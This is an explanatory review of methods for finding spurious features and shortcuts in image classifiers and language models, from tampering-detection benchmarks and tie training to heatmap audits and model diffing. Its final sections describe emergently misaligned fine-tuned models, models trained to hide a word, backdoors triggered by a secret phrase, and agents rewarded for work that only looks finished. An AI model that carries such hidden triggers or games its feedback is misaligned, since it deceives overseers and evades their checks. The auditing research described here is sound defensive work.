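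Each dataset has a trusted part, where the checks are always right, and an untrusted part, where they are sometimes wrong and the classifier's makers don't know on which examples. The intended rule is "yes if the outcome occurred", and the spurious rule is "yes if all the checks are positive". The two rules agree on every trusted example, just as the animal and the background agree in the source photos.

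Daniels and colleagues tested ACE and DivDis on two of these datasets, using the trusted examples as labeled data and the untrusted ones as unlabeled data. "Diamond in a Vault" consists of short computer programs, and the task is to predict whether a diamond is still in a vault at the end. It has 5,000 trusted and 20,000 untrusted training examples. In "Generated Stories", the task is to predict whether a company in a story really meets a profit target. This dataset has 3,825 training examples, of which only 11% are trusted.

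Daniels and colleagues assumed that whenever the outcome occurs, all the checks are positive. The two rules can then disagree only when the intended rule gives "no" and the spurious one gives "yes", so ACE looked only for that kind of disagreement. The assumption also makes it possible to choose between the heads without target labels, because the intended head must be the one that outputs "no" when they differ. If the checks could also miss real successes, this shortcut would sometimes fail.

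The results use AUROC, also called AUC, which here is the probability that a classifier scores a random real positive above a random fake one. Probing for evidence of tampering scored highest on both datasets, with 0.985 on Diamond in a Vault and 0.961 on Generated Stories. ACE came within 1% of probing on Diamond in a Vault. On Generated Stories, ACE scored lower than probing but substantially higher than the two baselines, which were training on trusted examples alone and predicting whether all the checks would be positive. DivDis also beat the baselines on both datasets but did worse than ACE, especially on Generated Stories.

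Roger and colleagues reported only 0.95 and 0.86 for the same probing method. Daniels and colleagues suspect that small differences in how the starting networks were trained explain the gap, and they caution against comparing the two sets of results directly.

Probing also uses information that ACE does not. It trains a probe to distinguish trusted examples from untrusted ones in which the checks disagree, such as two positive checks and one negative. The checks disagree in about 15% of the untrusted examples in Diamond in a Vault. If tampering always made every check positive, there would be no such examples, and ACE might be more useful. However, ACE may have benefited from the checks indirectly, because the benchmark supplies a network that has already learned to predict them, including on untrusted examples.

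The conditions also suited ACE, because Daniels and colleagues set its lower bound on the mix rate to 0.1, close to the actual share of fake positives among the untrusted examples (about 10%). But the test was harder than the ones on photos, because the untrusted examples were generally more complex than the trusted ones. The heads could have disagreed about complexity instead of tampering.

### Pairs of equally good options

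Tie training reduces reliance on spurious features by adding a cheap kind of label, so it is a useful comparison for methods that use unlabeled data. It applies to language models trained on preferences, where each training example is a pair of responses and a label for the better one. A common method, direct preference optimization (DPO), minimizes

−ln σ(m), where σ(m) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵐ).

The margin m measures how much training has raised the model's probability of the preferred response relative to that of the other response. Longer or more flattering responses may be preferred more often in the training data, so the model can lower its loss by favoring length or flattery. *Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier proof by some of the same researchers that, under simplifying assumptions, the model still relies on such features even with unlimited data of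 the same kind.

A tie is a pair of equally good responses that differ in irrelevant ways. Each response is equally likely to get the label "better", so the average loss is

−½ [ln σ(m) + ln σ(−m)].

The average loss is 0.69 when the margin m is 0 and 1.13 when m is 2 or −2. Favoring the wrong response raises the loss more than favoring the right one lowers it, so training pushes the margin toward zero. The responses are equally good, so any margin between them must come from irrelevant features, and the model can only shrink it by relying less on those features. The model still needs ordinary comparisons to learn what makes a response good.

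Moya and colleagues tested this by training Llama-3.2-1B, a language model with about 1 billion weights, to recommend one of two invented hotels. A hotel's quality depended on its price, distance and star rating, plus a random amount. Seven other details, including street number, building age and lobby size, did not affect quality, but they tracked it in 85% of cases, so better hotels had newer buildings and larger lobbies.

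The model learned from 5,000 ordinary comparisons. To create a tie, a program copied the better hotel from a comparison and replaced the copy's seven irrelevant details with those of another hotel. Moya and colleagues then tested the model on pairs of hotels in which the irrelevant details tracked quality, tracked it in reverse, or were random.

| Irrelevant details in the test | No ties | 500 random ties | 500 selected ties | 2,000 ties |
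|---|---|---|---|---|
| Track quality, as in training | 97.8% | – | – | 97.9% |
| Random | 73.4% | 85.7% | 92.9% | 95.8% |
| Track quality in reverse | 30.5% | 74.6% | 92.1% | 95.3% |

Without ties, the model performed very well on familiar data but chose the worse hotel more than two-thirds of the time when the correlation reversed. Ties nearly eliminated this problem without reducing performance on familiar data. In a second task, where the number of emojis in a response predicted the label, adding 2,000 ties lowered accuracy on familiar data from 96.1% to 92.6%, because emojis had helped the model predict labels in that data.

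The selected ties in the table are the ones with the largest margins, positive or negative, after ordinary training. If a model already scores two equal hotels the same, training on that tie changes nothing. On hotels, 300 selected ties worked better than 750 random ones. Someone with many ties can therefore use the model's outputs to find the ones that reveal its reliance on irrelevant details.

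Moya and colleagues also tested how much the model relied on the irrelevant details of a hotel. They changed only those details and measured the average squared margin between the two versions, which would be zero for a model that ignored them. In models retrained from scratch, the squared margin fell from 27.4 without ties to 0.5 with 2,000 ties. When they instead continued training the finished model with 2,000 ties added to the data, accuracy on reversed hotels rose to 80.2%, but the squared margin also rose, to 32.8. Judged by accuracy alone, the model would have seemed to rely less on the irrelevant details.

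In these experiments, making ties took almost no effort because the irrelevant details were already specified in a program. Moya and colleagues acknowledge that how to make useful ties for an unknown spurious feature is an open problem. People could mark pairs of real responses as equally good, and some of those pairs would differ in features nobody had thought of. But a judge swayed by confident wording may rate a wrong answer and a right one as equal, and training on that tie would weaken the model's preference for the right answer.

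### From small models to those of 2026

The language models in these tests have between 350 million and 4 billion weights. The leading models of late 2026 are far more capable and carry out long tasks on their own, so the scores are weak evidence of how well the same methods would work on them. The ambiguity doesn't depend on a model's size or capability, because rewards that fit two goals equally well don't favor the intended one.

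A more capable model may learn the intended goal in other ways, such as by reading an instruction to collect the coin, which the CoinRun agent could not do. An instruction might be enough for a game this simple, but instructions don't always work. In Canavan and colleagues' experiments, most methods found political leaning even when the prompt asked about factual correctness.

Moya and colleagues made one small comparison between model sizes by repeating the hotel task with Qwen3-4B, which has about 4 billion weights. Without ties, it was right on only 12.7% of reversed hotels, compared with 30.5% for the smaller Llama model. With 2,000 ties it reached about 82%, compared with 95.3%. These results don't show that larger models rely more on spurious features, because Qwen was trained only once, belongs to a different model family, and did as well as Llama or better on the emoji task. But they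 give no reason to expect the problem to disappear with size.

*Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a review of agents built on language models, describes a harder version of the problem than CoinRun. Training on feedback may reward work that looks correct instead of work that is correct, and over a long task even a small difference between these goals can affect many later actions before anyone notices. In CoinRun, a person could choose between the two goals by looking at two pictures, but that would not work here if a finished task and one that only looks finished produce the same picture, as they may. The tampering datasets are closer to this situation, but the researchers knew in advance which way the checks could be wrong.

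## Audits of trained classifiers

In most of the experiments so far, researchers had planted the shortcut and so knew what to look for. An audit instead searches a finished classifier for shortcuts that nobody planted. The auditor runs many images through the classifier, groups them by what the classifier responds to, and asks a person or a language model to name the feature each group shares. The auditor then uses a reliance test to check whether the classifier's answers depend on that feature.

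### Grouping heatmaps

Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn*, compute heatmaps with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). LRP starts from the classifier's score for a class, such as "horse", and divides it among the units one layer down, in proportion to what each contributed:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / Σₖ zₖⱼ) Rⱼ

Here Rⱼ is the relevance of unit j in the upper layer, and zᵢⱼ is unit i's contribution to unit j. If unit j has a relevance of 6 and its two inputs contributed in a ratio of two to one, they receive 4 and 2. LRP repeats this step down to the pixels, whose relevance values add up to the original score.

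Inspecting heatmaps one at a time is slow, so the same researchers developed spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), the method that Delzer and Bender later used to infer groups. SpRAy shrinks the heatmaps to a common size, clusters them, and uses numbers from the clustering step to estimate how many well-separated groups there are. A person then inspects the groups. Because SpRAy clusters heatmaps rather than photos, it can separate images that look alike but that the model classified for different reasons.

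Lapuschkin and colleagues applied SpRAy to classifiers trained on PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 photos of 20 kinds of object. One classifier used Fisher vectors, an older technique than deep networks. SpRAy sorted the horse photos into four groups based on this classifier's heatmaps. The heatmaps highlighted a horse and rider in one group, and hurdles and other riding equipment in another. In the last two groups, one of upright photos and one of wide photos, they highlighted a source tag in the corner. About a fifth of the horse photos had this tag, which nobody had noticed before researchers looked at heatmaps.

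The researchers then edited photos to test whether the classifier relied on the tag. Removing the tag greatly lowered the classifier's "horse" score, and pasting it onto a photo of a Ferrari changed the prediction from "car" to "horse". A deep network with similarly high accuracy relied on the horse and rider, and removing the tag barely affected its output.

The deep network had learned a different shortcut, which was to use the padding at the edges of airplane photos. The researchers had padded the photos because the network accepted only square images, and for airplanes the padding was mostly plain blue. Lapuschkin and colleagues had checked heatmaps for all 20 classes by hand without noticing the shortcut, and found it only with SpRAy. Changing the padding method then strongly affected the network's answers.

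Researchers call this kind of behavior a Clever Hans effect, after a horse that seemed to understand human language. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) recounts that Hans was responding to the questioner's facial expressions and could not answer when he couldn't see a face. Hiding the face tested whether Hans relied on it, just as a reliance test checks whether a classifier relies on a feature.

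### Grouping by internal activity

A heatmap shows which part of an image a classifier responds to, but not always which feature of that part. If the heatmap highlights the sky, the classifier may be using the sky's color, its texture or the lack of objects in it. Other audits therefore start from the activations in the last layer before the output. Each class score is a weighted sum of these activations.

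*UDIS* (Krishnakumar, Prabhu and colleagues, 2021) clusters test images by these activations and keeps only the clusters where accuracy is less than two-thirds of overall accuracy. The user sees each cluster with heatmaps, next to a similar cluster that the model classifies well. For a network that labels everyday objects, one cluster contained photos with computer or television screens that the model had wrongly labeled "cup", and another contained teddy bears labeled "bed". Krishnakumar and colleagues infer that cups often appear near screens in the training data, and teddy bears near beds. This is plausible, but they did not test it by removing the screens or the bears.

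Two larger audits examined ImageNet, whose standard version has 1,000 classes. Both looked for features in an adversarially trained network, meaning one trained to resist small, deliberately misleading changes to an image. Altering an image to activate part of such a network tends to produce something a person can recognize, while doing the same with an ordinary network usually produces what looks like noise.

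In *Spuriosity Rankings*, Wang, Moayeri and colleagues (2022) treated each unit in the last layer before the output as a possible feature. For each class, they took the five units that added most to the class score on average, giving 5,000 class-unit pairs. Some of these pairs came from an earlier study by two of the same researchers.

Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022), in *Spurious Features Everywhere*, instead look for combinations of units. They multiply each unit's activation by its weight in the score for one class, then apply PCA to the results for all training photos of that class. One of the main differences among the hummingbird photos, for example, is whether they show a bird feeder. The class score then splits exactly into a constant and one contribution from each component:

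score(x) = constant + α₁(x) + α₂(x) + …

For each of the 128 components with the most variation, Neuhaus and colleagues start from a plain gray image and alter it slightly to maximize α. They keep the 10 components whose images the classifier most confidently assigns to the class. For one hummingbird component, the image shows a feeder and no bird, which strongly suggests that a feeder alone can make the classifier answer "hummingbird".

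| | *Spuriosity Rankings* | *Spurious Features Everywhere* |
|---|---|---|
| Possible feature | One unit | A combination of units |
| Candidates per class | 5 | 10 |
| Judges | Five crowdworkers per candidate | One researcher, checked by a second person |
| Spurious features found | 630 | 322 |
| Classes with at least one | 357 | 233 |

### Deciding what counts as spurious

The counts in the table differ partly because the judges answered different questions. Wang and colleagues' crowdworkers saw the five training photos that most activated a unit, with heatmaps and altered versions that exaggerated whatever the unit detected. They said whether the highlighted part belonged to the main object, a separate object or the background. If most chose a separate object or the background, the unit counted as spurious. One unit in the class "Alpine ibex" counted as spurious because three workers thought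 the focus was on the mountain or background, while two thought it was on the animal.

Neuhaus and colleagues' labeler used a stricter rule, counting a component as spurious only if the generated image mainly showed something other than the class object, the five most activating photos consistently contained that thing, and the heatmaps mostly fell outside the object. Labeling took about 45 seconds per class, or 13 hours in all. The labeler marked 337 components, and 15 were dropped after a second person objected, leaving 322.

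Both procedures use a feature's location as evidence of whether it is intended. A mountain is not part of an ibex, so if a unit in an animal classifier responds to mountains, the feature is probably unintended. But a classifier could use an unintended feature of the object itself, such as traits of the most common horse breed in the training photos, and these judges would probably approve it. Later experiments address whether people read such visualizations correctly.

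A feature can also be spurious for one class and essential to another. One unit that Wang and colleagues examined responds to flowers, which are essential to "daisy" but spurious for "monarch butterfly". Deleting this unit to improve the butterfly class would harm the daisy class. About 400 of their 630 spurious features (63.8%) were essential to some other class, so an auditor needs a separate list of spurious features for each class.

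### Comparing photos with and without the feature

Wang and colleagues use existing photos to measure a classifier's reliance on spurious features. They rescale each unit to the same average and spread, then score each photo by how strongly it activates the spurious units for its class. The "spurious gap" is the classifier's accuracy on the 10 highest-scoring validation photos of a class minus its accuracy on the 10 lowest-scoring. All 89 models they tested had 10% to 30% lower accuracy when the spurious features were absent.

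The gap is easy to compute but hard to interpret, because the two sets of photos differ in other ways. An otter on land, for example, may also be in an unusual pose. Photos without the spurious feature can also show the object more clearly. A flame in the dark is a spurious feature of the lighter class, but Wang and colleagues point out that lighters are much easier to see in photos without one.

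In 15.7% of the classes, the gap was negative, meaning that models did worse when the spurious feature was present. For "car wheel", accuracy was 54.2% lower on photos that prominently showed the body of a car. A car body is spurious for "car wheel" but essential to several classes of car, and the models tended to choose one of those. Many of these answers were reasonable, so in classes like this the audit had found a problem with the labels as well as with the models. In the five classes with the most negative gaps, 80% of the validation photos with the strongest spurious features contained objects from more than one class, compared with 8% of those with the weakest.

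### Photos with the feature but not the object

A more direct test is to show the classifier the feature without the object. For each spurious component, Neuhaus and colleagues ranked 9 million photos from OpenImages, a public collection, by how strongly they activated it. From the top of each ranking, they chose photos that contained the feature but not the class object, such as feeders without hummingbirds and graffiti without freight cars. Two people had to agree on each photo. The resulting dataset, Spurious ImageNet, has 75 photos for each of 100 features.

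The measure is AUC, here the probability that the classifier gives a real hummingbird photo a higher "hummingbird" score than a photo with only the feeder. A classifier that ignores feeders should score close to 1. These are averages over the 100 features:

| Network | Trained on | Average AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 0.630 |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet | 0.803 |
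| ViT-B | ImageNet | 0.850 |
| ViT-B | A larger ImageNet, then the standard one | 0.917 |
| EVA-G | Several large collections, then ImageNet | 0.919 |

The features came from the first network, but the others also responded to them. More training data helped, partly because the larger ImageNet has separate classes for things like bird feeders. But classes such as "flagpole", where the spurious feature is the US flag, remained strongly affected.

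These photos also show two kinds of error that a spurious feature can cause. A feeder can lead a classifier to label a photo "hummingbird" when there is no hummingbird in it, and ordinary test photos rarely expose this error because they seldom show a feeder alone. A feeder can also override another class, as when the classifiers labeled photos of bees on a feeder "hummingbird" even though "bee" was an available label.

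Neuhaus and colleagues also removed the positive contributions of the marked components from the class scores, without retraining the network. This raised the first network's average AUC from 0.630 to 0.763 and lowered its ordinary accuracy from 57.4% to 56.8%. AUC rose by 0.025 or less in the stronger networks they tested.

Spurious ImageNet cannot be used to measure how often a feeder causes a classifier to err in ordinary use, because a photo entered the dataset only if at least two of four chosen classifiers had misclassified it. Measuring a false-positive rate, the share of negative examples that a classifier wrongly labels positive, requires examples chosen without regard to the classifier's answers.

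### A false-positive rate hidden by an average

*The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues, 2024) gives such a rate for a medical classifier. The paper, published in a journal in 2025 as *Explainable AI reveals Clever Hans effects in unsupervised learning models*, concerns networks that learn without class labels. Others often build classifiers on these networks, so one shortcut can spread to many uses.

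Kauffmann and colleagues built a classifier for COVID-19 on chest X-rays using PubMedCLIP, a network that learned by matching medical images with text. They combined 2,597 older scans from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), none of which showed COVID-19, with 535 scans from a GitHub collection that included patients with and without the disease. The classifier's balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracies on positive and negative scans, was 88.6%.

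That figure combines sources on which the classifier performed very differently. It got every NIH scan right. On the GitHub scans, its balanced accuracy was 75.2% and its false-positive rate was 40%, which means it correctly classified 60% of the negative scans and about 90% of the COVID-19 cases.

Suppose a hospital uses this classifier on 1,000 patients whose scans resemble the GitHub ones, and 100 of them have COVID-19:

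| | Classifier says COVID-19 | Classifier says no COVID-19 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 patients with COVID-19 | 90 | 10 |
| 900 patients without it | 360 | 540 |

Only 90 of the 450 patients with a positive result, or one in five, have the disease. The balanced accuracy of 88.6% on the combined test doesn't make this obvious. All the COVID-19 cases came from GitHub, so the classifier also found about 90% of them in the combined test. Together with the balanced accuracy, this implies a false-positive rate of only about 13%, because including the easy NIH scans lowered the rate from 40%.

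Kauffmann and colleagues could compute the 40% false-positive rate because they knew where each scan came from. To look for the cause without that information, they used BiLRP, an extension of LRP that shows which parts of two images make a network treat them as similar. For pairs of COVID-19 scans, the similarity came from written annotations on both X-rays. If negative GitHub scans have similar annotations, that would explain the false alarms. The false-positive rate alone can't confirm this explanation, since the two collections differ in many ways. One reliance test would be to erase the annotations and check whether the false alarms stop.

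BiLRP showed that CLIP, a general network trained to match images with text, treated two photos of garbage trucks as similar because both had a logo in the corner. To test the effect of logos, the researchers added one to every photo, and the accuracy of a truck classifier built on CLIP fell from 85.0% to 80.5%. SimCLR and Barlow Twins, two networks trained on images alone, responded to the truck itself. But on photos of fish, all three networks responded to the people rather than the fish.

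The last case Kauffmann and colleagues describe is a program that detects defective products by comparing each photo with photos of good ones. Heatmaps showed that part of the program's score came from very fine detail in the background. When they switched to a better method of resizing photos, which smooths out such detail, the program lost a feature it relied on, and the share of defects it missed rose from 4% to 26%.

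Kauffmann and colleagues attribute these shortcuts mainly to the training method. SimCLR and Barlow Twins, for example, learn to match different crops of the same photo, and a person in the center is often enough to match them. Wang and colleagues instead conclude that the data matters far more than the method, because spurious gaps varied 3.1 times as much between classes as between models. The two findings are compatible because nearly all of Wang and colleagues' models learned to predict the same labels from the same ImageNet photos, whereas CLIP learns from captions, for which a logo is useful.

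### Editing text and measuring the change

Photos with only the spurious feature can be hard to find, so many tests of whether a model relies on that feature use edited examples instead. *Unmasking the Clever Hans effect in AI models*, a recent review, describes the ideal edit as changing one or a few causes while holding everything else constant. Real edits fall short of this. Wang and colleagues abandoned an earlier test that added noise to parts of a photo because the edited photos looked unnatural and some models had been trained to tolerate noise.

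*UNMASK*, from August 2026, automates the whole audit for text classifiers:

1. A language model reads training examples without their labels and suggests surface patterns. It writes each as a line of code that returns true or false for any text.
2. A program runs the code on labeled examples and keeps the patterns that predict a label. Each pattern has to pass again on a separate set.
3. The program then looks at examples that contain a pattern but have a different correct label. If the classifier wrongly gives them the pattern's label more often than it gives that label to examples without the pattern, the pattern moves on.
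4. A language model rewrites examples to remove the pattern but preserve the correct label, and a second model checks the result. The pattern is confirmed if the classifier's probability for the associated label falls by a statistically significant amount of more than three percentage points.

The main test used BERT and RoBERTa, two small language models, trained on the sentence pairs in MultiNLI. The 625 suggestions led to 10 final patterns. All 10 passed the third step on both models, but the edits confirmed only nine for BERT and six for RoBERTa. These are five of them, with the drop in probability apparently measured on BERT:

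| Pattern | Label | Odds ratio | Drop, in points | Confirmed for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over half the words overlap | Follows | 3.18 | 13.2 | Both |
| Second sentence over 1.5 times as long | Neither | 3.26 | 11.1 | Both |
| Negation in the second sentence | Contradicts | 2.86 | 7.9 | Both |
| "There", "is" or similar, then "no" or "none" | Contradicts | 5.39 | 6.8 | BERT |
| "All" or similar, then "no" or similar | Contradicts | 10.01 | 7.4 | Neither |

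An odds ratio of 10.01 means that the odds of a contradiction are about 10 times as high when the pattern is present. *UNMASK* takes the last row as evidence that a strong correlation in the data does not necessarily affect the model. The fourth row is better evidence, since the drop on RoBERTa was below three points. In the last row, the average drop was almost as large as for negation, which passed. That pattern occurs in only 1% of contradictions, so there may have been too few examples to establish an effect.

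In a check of 100 accepted edits, 6 did not preserve the correct label. When an example contained several patterns, the language model removed them together by default, so the measured drop is an upper limit on the effect of any one pattern.

A test on movie reviews found 13 patterns common enough to check, such as strongly negative adjectives, and confirmed none of them. *UNMASK* treats this as the right outcome because such words express the sentiment that the classifier is supposed to detect. But an edit that keeps a review negative will usually replace "stupid" with another negative word, so even a classifier that only counted negative words would give the same answer. On online comments, the largest confirmed effect was for words like "idiot", although insults are a large part of what makes a comment toxic. The edits can show that a classifier depends on a pattern, but a person still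 has to decide whether that dependence is appropriate.

### An audit without class labels

*SPELUNKA* (Parent, Agarwal and colleagues, October 2026) audits models that rank images by how well they match a written query. Accuracy often can't be measured for this task because there are no correct answers to compare with, as when someone searches a set of faces for "good".

SPELUNKA has one model write a caption for every image and another extract the objects and descriptions from the captions. It then computes, for each extracted term,

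difference = share of top-ranked images with the term − share of all images with the term.

One model's top results for "good" had a higher share of smiling faces than the full set of faces. In its top results for "person", the share of images described as showing an "Asian woman" was 18.7 percentage points higher than in the full set. When Parent and colleagues repeated the "person" query on a second set of faces, 14 of 15 differences were in the same direction as in the first.

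The captions don't have to be perfect. If the captioning model mentions a smile for 80% of smiling faces and for 10% of the others, the expected difference in smile mentions between the top-ranked images and the rest is 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7 times the true difference in smiles, so its direction is still correct. This assumes that the captioning model's error rates are the same in both groups. The assumption could fail if the captioning model and the audited model share a bias, for example if both detect smiles more readily on some faces.

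On Waterbirds, SPELUNKA extracted "water", "ocean", "trees" and "forest" as frequent terms without labels for birds or backgrounds. Parent and colleagues count this as recovering the known shortcut. The terms are the right candidates, but any good captioning model would use them for birds pasted onto lakes and forests, so their frequency in the test images does not show that a classifier relies on the backgrounds.

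In a more convincing experiment, Parent and colleagues turned a random half of a set of television photos gray and ranked all of them by the query "expensive". None of the top 20 were gray, which would happen by chance about once in a million tries. Because they chose the photos at random, the gray televisions probably didn't differ from the others in any other way. When the researchers removed the part of the query's internal representation that corresponded to "black-and-white", gray photos appeared at about the expected rate.

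### Which labels each audit needs

None of these audits requires attribute annotations, but most use class labels at some stage.

| Method | Use of class labels | What names the features |
|---|---|---|
| SpRAy | To select the photos of one class | A person |
| *UDIS* | To find clusters with low accuracy | A person |
| *Spuriosity Rankings* | To group photos and measure accuracy | Crowdworkers |
| *Spurious Features Everywhere* | To group training photos | Two people |
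| *UNMASK* | To find patterns that predict a label | A language model |
| BiLRP | None | A person |
| *SPELUNKA* | None | Captioning and language models |

When an audit uses labels only to group photos, the classifier's predictions could probably replace them. Neuhaus and colleagues found that the five most important units for each class were the same whether they grouped photos by true label or by predicted class. An auditor with only unlabeled photos could therefore still list candidate features. Measuring accuracy always requires true labels, and the audits that don't use class labels depend on other outside information, such as a captioning model or a person's judgment.

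### What audits find and what they miss

Unlike a test with a planted shortcut, an audit can find shortcuts that the test's designers did not anticipate. Researchers often use CelebA to study gender as a spurious feature for hair color. When Wang and colleagues audited a classifier for blond and brown hair, they found units that responded to faces instead of hair. The photos that activated these units most differed in skin color from those that activated them least. The classifier may therefore fail on blond people with brown skin, and a test that only compares results by gender would not measure this.

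Heatmaps can also help when a spurious feature appears in every example of a class. If every cow in a collection stands on grass, heatmaps of those photos could highlight the grass, and the classifier's developers would then know to look for photos of cows on sand.

In an audit, nobody knows how many shortcuts the model has, so failures are harder to detect than in a test with planted shortcuts, where researchers know the answer. Neuhaus and colleagues applied their method to the network behind the single-unit annotations that Wang and colleagues use, and found the hummingbird feeder shortcut, which those annotations had missed. Several of the five units chosen for "hummingbird" had responded to similar photos, so none of the five captured the feeder. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that five units per class cannot capture every spurious feature. *UDIS* examines only clusters with low accuracy,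 so it will miss any shortcut that works on the test images, such as the copyright tag.

An audit can also miss a shortcut that it has no way to describe. *UNMASK* examined a set of preference data on how precisely responses follow instructions, and none of its 95 suggested patterns passed. *UNMASK* acknowledges that this result could mean either that the data has no surface shortcuts or that it has some that a line of code cannot express, such as a writing style.

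Even when someone has thought to test for a feature, a clean result doesn't rule out errors. If a classifier labels none of 200 randomly chosen photos of empty bird feeders "hummingbird", its true false-positive rate could still be about 1.5%, since a classifier with that rate would pass the test about 5% of the time. At that rate, it would mislabel about 15,000 of a million such photos.

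## Audits of language models

A classifier chooses from a fixed list of classes, but a language model can write anything, so nobody can list all its possible mistakes in advance. Companies often fine-tune a finished model, training it further on a smaller dataset for a particular purpose, and this can teach it things they did not intend. For example, models fine-tuned to write insecure code sometimes give malicious advice on unrelated subjects, an effect known as emergent misalignment. To look for such effects without knowing what they are, researchers run ordinary, unlabeled text through a model and examine its activations.

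### Splitting activations into features

One unit of a language model often responds to several unrelated concepts, which makes single activations hard to interpret. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that tries to rewrite the activations as features that each stand for one concept. *The Anatomy of Alignment* (2025) describes its two parts. An encoder turns a list x of activations into a longer list f of features, and a decoder rebuilds the activations from those features:

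f = ReLU(W₁x + b₁)

x̂ = W₂f + b₂

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts the matrices W and vectors b to make x̂ as close to x as possible while keeping most features at zero. If all the features could be active at once, the SAE could copy the activations, and the features would be no easier to interpret than the activations. Each column of W₂ is a direction in the activations, so the SAE describes each list of activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary.

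A person or another language model then reads the passages that activate each feature most and names the feature. This produces a long list of candidate features. As with probes, finding a feature in the activations doesn't show that the model uses it.

### Comparing two versions of a model

An auditor who wants to know what fine-tuning changed can run the same text through the model before and after and compare the activations. This is called model diffing. Kassem, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving Your MNEME*, built an automated version with four steps:

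1. Run about 200 million tokens (words or parts of words) of general text through both models and record the activations in the 14th layer. The text comes from the Pile, a broad collection of documents, or from a collection of chatbot conversations. It excludes the data used for fine-tuning and evaluation.
2. Train a crosscoder, which is an SAE with one encoder and two decoders. The encoder reads both models' activations together, and each decoder rebuilds the activations of one model.
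3. Measure how strongly each feature figures in each model.
4. Have a language model describe each feature from the passages that activate it most, then reduce the description to a short category such as "chemistry".

For one model, the crosscoder turned 3,584 activations into 114,688 features. The third step removes feature j from the reconstruction and finds the number β that best fills the gap:

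β = the value that minimizes ‖h − ĥ₋ⱼ − βdⱼ‖²

Here h is one model's activations, ĥ₋ⱼ is their reconstruction without feature j, and dⱼ is the feature's direction in that model. If β were 0.9 before fine-tuning and 0.2 after, fine-tuning would have suppressed the feature. (To study unlearning, the researchers compared the lengths of each feature's two decoder directions instead.)

Kassem and colleagues looked for three kinds of side effect. Unlearning, which trains a model to forget hazardous knowledge, can also lower its scores in related subjects. Fine-tuning on insecure code can make a model's other answers harmful, and even fine-tuning on harmless data can make it more likely to follow harmful instructions. For comparison, they asked GPT-4o to guess the side effects from the subject of the fine-tuning.

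| Change to the model | MNEME | GPT-4o's guess | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlearning hazardous biology (three models) | 88–96% | 41–47% | 47% |
| Fine-tuning on insecure code | 68.2% | 27.9% | 49.7% |
| Fine-tuning on 10 examples of total obedience | 82.2% | 37.1% | 48.7% |
| Fine-tuning on ordinary instructions | 92.9% | 94.1% | 49.9% |

The paper calls these figures accuracy, but they measure recall, the share of real side effects that the method found, so false alarms don't lower them. If unlearning lowered a model's scores in 10 of 50 subjects, and MNEME flagged 9 of those and 20 others, its "accuracy" would be 90%. Flagging all 50 subjects would raise it to 100%. The insecure-code result is more convincing because Kassem and colleagues also report that MNEME raised no false alarms there.

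Some of the paper's figures conflict. It gives both 88% and 98% for one of the three unlearned models. In a separate test of which subjects the insecure-code model had become worse at, it reports 92.2% accuracy and 63.0% recall, although the two are equal under its definition.

MNEME lists changed features without separating intended changes from unintended ones. If developers meant to make a model unlearn biology but not chemistry, the list could include both. Only someone who knows the purpose of the training can tell which changes were intended. Kassem and colleagues also acknowledge that their evidence is correlational. Confirming that a changed feature causes a change in behavior would require a reliance test.

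### Traces on unrelated text

*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) uses much less text and no SAE. It examines 33 experimental models, each fine-tuned on a single narrow subject:

- 20 had learned false facts, such as wrong advice on baking cakes, from invented documents.
- 6 had learned from bad medical advice, risky financial advice or encouragement of extreme sports, and had become misaligned more broadly.
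- 6 had learned to play a guessing game in which they hide a particular word.
- 1 had acquired a love of cats from training on nothing but sequences of numbers, an effect known as subliminal learning.

The method runs 10,000 unrelated texts through each fine-tuned model and its original version. For each of the first five tokens, it subtracts the original's middle-layer activations from the fine-tuned model's and averages the differences across texts. Averaging largely cancels out changes that depend on the text but preserves a shift that occurs on every text. If the texts are independent, averaging 10,000 of them reduces the random variation by a factor of 100, so even a small constant shift stands out.

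There are two ways to read the shift. One is to insert it into a short prompt and see which tokens the model predicts. These included "stocks" and "investments" for the model trained on financial advice, and "cat" and "kitty" for the one trained on numbers. The other is to add the shift to the activations while the model writes. With the shift added this way, the model trained on false baking facts began a text about the science of cakes when asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist.

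To measure how useful this is, the study gave the readings to an agent based on GPT-5, which had to work out what each model had been fine-tuned to do. The agent could also send prompts to both versions of each model. Another language model, which was given the answer, graded the agent's conclusions.

| What the agent had | Broad purpose found | Detailed account |
|---|---|---|
| Readings and 5 prompts | 91% of models | 30% |
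| Readings only | 82% | 24% |
| 50 prompts, no readings | 39% | 1% |

The study then tested the shift's effect by running the original and fine-tuned models on the same text and replacing only the fine-tuned model's activations along the direction of the shift with the original model's. This made three fine-tuned models worse at predicting their fine-tuning documents, and two of them better at predicting general text. The third became slightly worse at predicting general text, but about as much as when the study replaced its activations along unrelated directions. The shift is therefore a kind of spurious feature in the two that improved, which had learned something like a bias toward baking, whatever the text, that helps on the training documents but hurts elsewhere.

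The shift can form because every fine-tuning document has the same subject. Adding 4,000 general texts to 40,000 fine-tuning documents weakened the traces considerably. With equal numbers of each, the agents could no longer reliably identify even the broad purpose. In some cases the models also learned the false facts less well. Broad fine-tuning, the kind that turns a raw model into a chatbot, left few traces or none. The 91% figure therefore applies to narrowly trained models and probably overstates what the method could find in a major company's chatbot.

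### When the text lacks the behavior

Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) argue in *Watch the Weights* that methods that read activations can find only behavior that shows up on the text they use, so that text must resemble the unknown training data. For example, a backdoor can make a model drop its safety rules when a prompt contains a secret trigger phrase. If the auditor's text never includes the phrase, the activations will not reveal the backdoor.

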